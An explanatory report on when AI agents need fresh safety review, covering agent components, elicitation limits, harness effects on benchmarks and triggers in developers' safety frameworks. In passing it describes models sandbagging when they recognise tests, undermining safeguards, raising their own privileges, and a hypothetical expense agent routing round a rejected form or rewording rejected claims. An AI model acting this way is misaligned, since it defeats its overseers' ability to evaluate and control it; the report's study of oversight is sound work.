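# Reviewing new capabilities in AI agents: when a change requires fresh approval before deployment

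## What it means to approve an AI agent, and to approve it again

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, reads the result and adjusts in a loop until it finishes the task or needs a person to step in. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications.

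Before an AI agent is deployed, someone has to decide that it is fit for use, based on evidence of what it could do in testing. Later, the developer may train a better model, a customer may connect the agent to a new system, or a user may discover an ability that the testers missed. In each case, the organisation has to decide whether its earlier approval still holds or the agent needs a new review.

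### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained system that chooses the next action. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. This report adds permissions as a fifth part, because a user can change them without changing the others. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's consent.

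Anthropic's own example is an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and files it. Changing any one of the five parts can change what happens:

- A stronger model may notice, when the system flags a hotel charge, that it does not know the spending cap, and offer to look up the policy. A weaker one may simply try again.
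- If the harness contains an instruction never to submit without confirmation, the agent waits. Delete the instruction and it files the claim.
- Without the expense software among its tools, the agent can read a receipt but cannot file it.
- If the user switches the permission for opening the shared drive from "needs approval" to "always allow", the agent fetches the policy without asking.
- On a laptop inside the company network the agent can reach data that it could not reach from a personal phone.

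In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, in which it had to judge whether a published specialist model would help and, if so, operate it correctly. Across more than 18,000 runs, they varied how much information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly they prompted it to check its work, how long it could run (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and which of three model sizes it used. Information had a larger effect than the time limit or model size. Extra time helped only when the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, so a reviewer who assesses each change separately could miss their combined effect. Telling the agent to verify its answer barely changed its behaviour, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it a good deal. The three models came from one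 family and the tasks were harmless science, so the ranking of factors may not hold for other models or for tasks such as hacking.

A test result therefore applies to a model and its harness together, and an approval that names only the model leaves out much of what the reviewers tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that current evaluations rank fixed pairs of model and harness with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but rank models alone with a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that the harness should have its own version, especially because agents are gaining the ability to modify their own harnesses.

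### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

An agent's capability is what it can do when it is trying and has good prompts and tools. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Most approval procedures for advanced models start with capability, because an agent that cannot carry out a cyberattack will not do so, even if it is inclined to.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent can do in some domain. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes evaluations ranging from cheap automated question sets to expensive studies in which novices work through a simulated sequence of dangerous steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often they succeed. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer, or underperformed on purpose. Elicitation,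 the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, is therefore important.

Test scores are of little use for approval until someone has decided what level matters. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger protection. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. Developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, so people have to judge whether numerical test scores show that a model has reached one.

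A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a capability causes harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use them, restrict who gets access, and limit an agent's credentials or its connection to the internet. Most safeguards leave the capability in place. A reviewer can approve a very capable agent if its safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards turn out to be weaker than the tests suggested, the reviewer may have to withdraw approval, even if the agent has gained no new capabilities.

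### Four things called approval

People use "approval" and "certification" to mean at least four different things, only some of which involve anyone outside the company that wants to use or sell the agent.

The most familiar form of approval, already in use, is a developer's internal decision, in which the company gives itself permission. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also states that its leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, and that the board can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before it goes to outside customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is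 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

The law also requires some documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a Model Report, which the company prepares under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and which also serves as the Transparency Report required by California law. The developer writes the report, and the framework describes no stage at which an authority licenses the model for release. Some regulated products, such as medical devices, do need an authority's approval before release. Publishing a report is separate from approving the agent, though it can expose a bad decision to criticism.

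Third parties also issue certificates, but the ones developers hold tend to cover how well a company protects its systems and data, not what an agent can do. OpenAI, for example, lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and SOC 2 audits, which examine a company's controls. Certificates for how autonomously an agent may act are still only proposals.

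Outside assessment of AI models has grown, but it produces reports rather than certificates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. According to the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will report its methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

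The last kind of approval is the authorisation an organisation gives when it lets an agent into its own systems. A hospital or bank does this in practice whenever it switches an agent on, and Anthropic urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they allow. A formal version is still largely a proposal. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes "Operational Certification", in which one group would produce evidence that the system stays within acceptable limits, a separate group would verify that evidence, and a board or committee would set the standard of proof.

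Some proposals would also hold the developer's decision to a shared standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a defined capability limit. Their text doesn't specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play.

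### What "re-certification" usually means

In fields with formal certification, an outside body issues the first certificate and can refuse to renew it. Most AI agents have no such body, so "re-certification" is often a borrowed word for a company repeating its own internal decision. Readers who see the term can ask who had the power to refuse approval.

The borrowed word does carry a sound idea, which Srivastava and Sah express in a short formula. An organisation should take a decision D, such as keeping an agent in service, only when

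Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the organisation can be that the decision is justified, given the evidence E. The organisation sets the bar τ(D) in advance, and sets it higher where a mistake would do more harm. Approval therefore depends on evidence, which goes out of date. Users change their habits and the surrounding systems change, so confidence can fall below the bar even if nobody has changed the agent. Srivastava and Sah sketch the decline as Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀)), where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of approval, t₀, and λ is the rate at which the evidence goes out of date. They infer that organisations should base the interval between reviews on that rate rather than on a fixed schedule.

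The formula shows that a review can become due even when the agent has not changed. It can't be used to determine when to retest, because Srivastava and Sah present the confidence score as a concept and don't prescribe a way to measure it. They also call the smooth curve an illustration, since real evidence often fails abruptly.

### Newly observed and newly enabled capabilities

Suppose a form rejects a claim from the expense agent, and an accountant notices that the agent has written a short program to submit the claim by another route. Nobody has changed the model, the tools or anything else, so this capability is newly observed. If the company then connects the same agent to its payment system, the agent can send money for the first time, a capability newly enabled by that change.

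Discovering a new capability in an unchanged agent calls for a different response from planning a change that would enable one. In the first case, the organisation's earlier understanding of the agent was incomplete, and the agent may have been using the capability for months. Reviewers therefore have to examine what it has already done as well as what it might do next. In the second case, the earlier evidence may have been sound for the earlier setup, and the organisation can hold the change back until the review is over.

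Even an unchanged agent can be expected to do surprising things. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Outcomes also vary by chance when nothing changes. Repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variation in outcomes in the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, so an agent may do something for the first time on its thousandth run even though it always had a small chance of doing it.

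Some cases fall between the two. If an outsider publishes a better prompting method, users can get more out of the deployed agent even though it hasn't changed. Replacing the model can also invalidate the reasons for parts of the agent that stayed the same. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve.

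### A review in five steps

Organisations name the stages of a review differently, but most of what they do fits under five headings. OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, illustrates several of them, although that was a first approval, not a repeat.

1. Notice. Has something appeared or changed that could make the evidence behind the approval no longer apply? A stated condition that obliges the organisation to start a review is called a trigger. With Astra, the prompt was an internal evaluation that found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August.

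2. Screen. Does the matter need a full review? Screening has to be quick, so it relies on automated tests and expert judgement. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score on them does not prove that it has. Benchmarks can also mislead in the other direction: the Frontier Model Forum points out that a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even in a model that scores lower on traditional tests. For Astra, OpenAI's preliminary conclusion was that it could not rule out the Critical level.

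3. Test. What can the agent do, with which tools and access, and do the safeguards hold? This is the slow part, with specialists who attack the system on purpose and, sometimes, outside evaluators. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements while the evaluations continued.

4. Decide. May the organisation deploy the agent, and on what terms? On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", a finding about the model and its equipment together. A Critical rating need not end in a refusal. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes another model that OpenAI placed at that level in November and released only to a small group of vetted customers.

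5. Record. What exactly did the organisation approve, on what evidence, and what would make the approval lapse? A usable record identifies the version of the model and the harness, and lists the tools, permissions and environment that the reviewers assumed. OpenAI commits itself to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions can then serve as triggers for the next review.

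## What counts as a new capability

A record of what an organisation approved helps later reviewers only if they can tell when an agent has gone beyond it. An agent may do something for the first time because its abilities have improved, because someone has given it more tools or other resources, or because it is more inclined to use an ability it already had. Each explanation requires different evidence, so reviewers need separate terms for them.

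### Capability, propensity and access

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). For example, an agent that refuses to write malicious code may still be competent to write it.

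Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why propensity needs its own kind of measurement. More capability should never make an agent worse at a task, so testers can model its chance of success as a curve that only rises:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. A propensity, by contrast, can be too strong as well as too weak. Offered a certain $10, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a reckless agent chooses badly and so does a very cautious one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves:

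P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of that range. In tests on six families of models, propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The questions were deliberately easy and covered traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so this is quite different from measuring an agent's tendency to evade monitoring.

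Access is the set of tools, data, permissions and running time that an agent has in a particular deployment. Researchers often call these affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an agent that may know how to correspond by email but cannot do so until someone connects it to a mail system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice tells developers to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities.

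An agent's capability, access and propensity can each change while the other two stay the same. If the developer of the expense agent swaps in a model that can read handwritten receipts, and the agent's tools and habits stay the same, only its capability has changed. If the company opens a payroll folder to the agent, which already had the skill to read such files, only its access has changed. And if a manager tells the agent to get every claim through by the end of the month, it may start rewording rejected claims. It already had the skill and tools to do that, so only its propensity has changed.

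The harness belongs on the capability side of this division. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of model and harness. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also counts the harness as part of the agent, and treats permissions and the workspace as part of the agent's job. A better harness can therefore make an agent more capable even if the model stays the same. Tools belong on both sides, because adding one changes both what the agent can reach and what the harness shows the model.

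### Why a test result is a lower bound

When an agent completes a task in a test, it can do that task. When it fails, testers learn only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much time. Call E the set of all the ways in which anyone could prompt and equip the agent, and T the ways the testers tried. Since T is only part of E,

best result over T ≤ best result over E

Under-elicitation is the gap between what an agent can do and what tests show it can do. Testers can narrow this gap by searching harder for ways to draw out the agent's capabilities, but they can't know that they have closed it, so OpenAI treats its own test results as lower bounds on what its models can do.

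Developers try to narrow the gap. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If it plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, because outsiders will be able to do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model.

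The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on real software bugs whose fixes were already public. In early runs with web access, agents built on models from two families fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, and Liu and Han discarded those runs. A lucky run can also make an agent look more capable than it is, and an agent that recognises a test may deliberately do worse.

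An agent may score higher on a later test only because the testers found a better way to draw out abilities it already had. They can check by running the old agent with the new method. If the old agent's score rises too, the method accounts for at least part of the gain. For deciding on a review, then, a capability is new when the evidence behind the approval doesn't cover it, whether or not the agent has changed.

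### How much a harness can add

The best-known attempt to put a size on such gains is now three years old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied what they called post-training enhancements: tools, prompting methods, harnesses and small amounts of further training that developers add to a finished model. Different studies had measured these on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

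1. Measure the performance p of a model that used an amount C of computing power in training, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate how much training compute, C′, an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain was above 20. Its further training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5.

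Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests. Recent studies of harnesses mostly report results in percentage points, which nobody can convert into compute without knowing how each model's scores rise with training. These studies have better controls, but their results differ sharply on how much a harness matters.

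The largest well-documented effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 the organisation that runs it tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Those were the best scores in each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

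| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differed in memory. The Standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and when the conversation gets long, it replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July about an earlier model, explains why this matters so much. In the official harness, that earlier model lost its reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters,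 it also began to lose its oldest moves.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in the model, and the remaining 37 points came with the change of harness and settings. NVIDIA claims a bigger effect from its own agent system, from 30% to 100% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16% for the model, but the 100% is NVIDIA's own figure for the whole system, including the added software.

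On coding tests, reported scores for the same model can differ widely between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same benchmark, and that a single model's scores varied by nearly 48 points on another leaderboard. Liu and Han object that most such figures come from single runs, and that ten repeats of one unchanged setup can differ by up to 6 points. A poor connection between harness and test can also distort the results. In an earlier study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

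In their own experiment, they ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) and reran each model with nothing changed. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. On a larger set of 445 tasks, where they could put firm limits on the differences, the harnesses scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions depended on the model. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, in runs where it let the output limit cut off the model's answers. With another, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

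Other studies also found that the model usually matters more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), scores varied 5.2 times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's usual general-purpose ones, by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Claude Code came out ahead in about half of random resamplings of the data (50.7%), and Codex in 14.5%. METR's less formal trials during 2025 had also shown no major improvement.

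A harness can still change how dependable or expensive an agent is. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three models long AI research tasks. The best of three attempts hardly varied between harnesses, but the average varied more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the amount of text an agent processed per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Someone with a fixed budget could buy many more attempts with the cheaper harness.

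These findings most likely differ because of what each harness leaves out. The coding harnesses all let a model build on its earlier work, so swapping one for another adds little. ARC Prize's Standard harness leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, in games that depend on learning from experience. If so, a reviewer learns more from checking what the old harness left out than from any average effect. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found, partly reassuringly, that models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers counted only perfectly completed tasks, and a dangerous task may be one that an agent has to complete perfectly.

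### Six hard cases

A new tool can change what an agent can do even when its weights stay the same. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and execute its own programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to navigate, handle combat and predict the patrols. Astra could already write code, so only the ability to run it was new. Whether the combination counts as a new capability depends on which tools the reviewers assumed the agent might have. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help, so its reviewers have to consider tools that nobody has attached yet. A hospital that approved an agent without a code tool has not considered what the agent could do with one.

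The Astra comparison is an example of improving the harness while keeping the same model. The weights did not change and the agent got no new tools for playing the games, yet it went from failing many of them to solving nearly all. The new capability belongs to the model and harness together, so an organisation whose approval names only the model would have no formal reason to review the agent again.

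When a company lets the same agent run for days, it has changed the agent's access, and the extra time may add surprisingly little. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times its original budget of text, 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and its measured time horizon barely moved. But work that lasts for days is seldom just a longer version of work that lasts an hour. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent has to keep track of what it is doing across waiting periods and outside events, which usually calls for a harness with better memory. Long runs also multiply rare behaviour. If an agent has a chance p of doing something harmful in any given hour, and the hours are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in n hours is

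1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of showing a behavior in each hour it runs, it has about a 7% chance of showing it at least once over three days. The agent's ability and hourly tendency are the same in the longer run, but a reviewer who watched for only one hour would probably not have seen the behavior.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. The small model gains abilities, but the larger model may already have had all of them when reviewers approved it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that learning from a larger model's explanations improves a model about as much as ten times the compute would. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it distils a model that fell below its High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. That is sensible for capability,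 and the Frontier Model Forum describes a similar method, in which developers show that a new model is broadly weaker than one they have already judged safe. The Forum also warns that a model with similar general scores can be stronger in a narrow area that matters for risk. Reviewers should also check propensity separately, because the small model learns only from the examples its developers chose, and these may include few refusals. Testers can also underestimate such a model by choosing the wrong harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records of one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

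When someone discovers an ability that an agent already had, only the evidence is new. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the official harness. When OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and switched on compaction, it scored 38.3% with the same weights. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so its customers had been using a stronger agent than the published score indicated.

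The last case is an agent that becomes more willing to use an ability it already had. This can happen without retraining. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how testers can move a model from one extreme of a trait to the other by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. A new capability test would show no difference, since testers already push the agent to do its utmost. The change removes the basis for approval if the reviewers decided that the agent could do the harmful thing but wouldn't. If they decided that it couldn't, their reasoning still holds. OpenAI's framework considers "ability and propensity" together when it describes two risks, models that distort their test results and models that undermine their safeguards. OpenAI expects the safety argument for a highly capable model to hold even if the model turns out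 to have either the ability or the inclination to undermine its safeguards.

### Can a review ever be finished?

An obvious objection to treating every test result as a lower bound is that reviewers could never finish. If no amount of testing can show that an agent lacks an ability, any newly published prompting technique would reopen every existing approval. Organisations would either review endlessly or, more likely, stop taking the principle seriously.

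The usual reply is that an approval doesn't have to cover everything an agent could ever do. It can cover this model in this harness, with read-only access to these folders, for runs of up to two hours, in the hands of trained staff. Call K the ways of using the agent that those conditions allow. Then

best result over T ≤ best result over K ≤ best result over E

and the reviewers have to worry only about the gap between T and K, which is much smaller than the gap between T and E. OpenAI works roughly like this. It fits the depth of its elicitation to the access it expects people to have, and it reopens the question when a significant change in deployment conditions means that its existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

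The reply works well for access, which an organisation can list and control. It's weaker for prompting, because users can type whatever they like within the approved conditions, and someone may find a better technique the day after the review. OpenAI says it watches for such techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one reviewers consider dangerous, to leave room for improvements nobody has found yet. Both measures make it reasonable to stop testing for now, though the review still isn't final.

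Conditions on approval hardly work for a developer that releases a model's weights, because anyone can then change the harness, add tools or train the model further. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since some of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey used less than 0.01% of the original training compute. The agent itself can also break the conditions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An approval that depends on limited access is therefore reliable only if controls stop the agent from widening that access.

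## Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

An approval limited to certain conditions is useful only if someone notices when those conditions change. Developers try to catch such changes by writing triggers into their safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they test their models and when they strengthen safeguards. When a trigger is clear, staff don't have to debate every update afresh. But companies can change their own triggers. Anthropic replaced its main triggers in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

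### Five kinds of trigger

Most triggers respond to one of five things: the computing power used in training, the passage of time, a test score, a change in how people deploy the model, or an unexpected result.

| Kind of trigger | When it fires | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A new model used some multiple of the compute behind an earlier one | Large training runs, before anyone has tested the result | Gains from prompts, tools, harnesses and cheap further training |
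| Calendar | A set period has passed since the last review | Small changes that add up, including better prompting methods that outsiders publish | A large jump soon after a review |
| Test score | The model reaches a score that the developer chose in advance | Gains from any source, if they show up in the test | Abilities that the test doesn't cover or that testers failed to draw out |
| Change in deployment | Someone adds tools, permissions or users, or releases the weights | Capabilities that the change newly enables | Abilities the agent already had, and changes nobody reports |
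| Unexpected result | Someone sees the agent do something that the earlier evidence didn't predict | Some of what the other triggers let through | Anything nobody has noticed yet |

A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before it has a model to test, so it can schedule a compute-triggered review in advance. But compute reveals little about the rest of the agent. For example, a compute trigger would not have prompted a review when a change of harness and settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

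Calendar triggers are hard to dispute because nobody has to judge how much has changed. But they make staff repeat tests when little has changed, and a deadline can lead to hurried work. Triggers based on test scores come closest to what reviewers want to know, but they depend on good elicitation. Triggers based on unexpected results always come late, because the agent has already done what worries people.

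Suppose the company using the expense agent connects it to the payment system. This doesn't change the model's training compute or its score on any test that doesn't include a payment tool, and the next scheduled review may be months away. Only a trigger for changes in deployment would require a review before the agent starts sending money.

### OpenAI's general test

OpenAI reviews a launch or an update under its Preparedness Framework if there is "a plausible chance" that the model will cross a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks that come with it. A Safeguards Report describes the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. An upgrade to a model already above the High threshold in biology may need nothing new if it stays well short of Critical and the existing safeguards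 still fit. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

A "plausible chance" is a low bar, since nobody has to show that the model will probably reach the threshold. But the test is narrow because OpenAI sets thresholds in only three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that became much better at expense fraud would not meet the test, although OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms.

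Greater independence doesn't necessarily meet the test either. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a research subject. It says it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) only if the model has reached High or Critical in one of the three main areas.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

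- Every frontier model that it plans to release to outside users. The planned release is enough, whatever the model scores.
- Any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use.
- Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.
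- Incremental updates or distilled models whose capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount.

None of these depends on a fixed amount of compute. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework doesn't rely on legal compute thresholds.

The clause on deployment conditions matters most for agents, because it can require a review even when the model hasn't changed. Its wording leaves a lot to judgement. An email connector might be a significant new feature for an agent that reads confidential files but a trivial one for an agent that checks the weather. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. The clause can trigger a review only if OpenAI knows about the change, and a customer can connect a model to its own tools without telling OpenAI.

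The clause on updates has a practical problem, because staff usually have to test an update to learn whether its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. A footnote makes testing less likely for some models. OpenAI usually exempts models distilled from one below the High threshold from additional safety measures, and the footnote extends this exemption to fine-tuned and quantised versions of a below-High model. It doesn't cover versions of a model that had already crossed the threshold. The exemption is reasonable for quantising, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run and seldom adds abilities. Fine-tuning can add substantial ability in a narrow area, so the exemption is safest when someone at least runs the automated tests.

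### From automated tests to a finding

Once a deployment falls under the framework, OpenAI reviews the model's capabilities in stages. Staff begin with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the real danger. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that might affect how to interpret them.

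The group can reach one of three findings:

1. The model has crossed the threshold. The group recommends the corresponding safeguards, if OpenAI has not already put them in place and assessed them.
2. The model has not crossed it. The group may reach this finding, and recommend no further action, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
3. The evidence isn't good enough. The group asks for a "deep dive", which may involve experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

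The automated tests therefore act as a trigger for the specialists' longer ones. OpenAI chose this design because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and can't run a long laboratory study each time. But if the automated tests miss an ability, the specialists may never examine it. OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to check whether the automated tests still work, and the group can weigh other evidence besides the scores.

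If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before formally finding that it has. If the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it checks the information and reviews whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Such evidence can prompt a review even when the model's capabilities are what the reviewers thought they were.

These clauses come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, which OpenAI is replacing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it is doing so because models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It placed Astra at the Critical level two weeks after announcing the rewrite. The posts that OpenAI's *Safety* page lists from 30 October to 9 November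 2026 include no new framework. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has published one elsewhere, so anyone relying on the wording of version 2 should check for a successor.

### Reviews at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before internal use and before external release. The move to the next stage triggers each review, whatever the model scored on capability tests. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out different protections for each stage, starting with research.

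During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, or closed computing environments. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post, frontier models now train behind several layers of isolation without live internet access, and OpenAI asks for stronger evidence throughout training that they behave as intended. Reviews can therefore start before a model is finished. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

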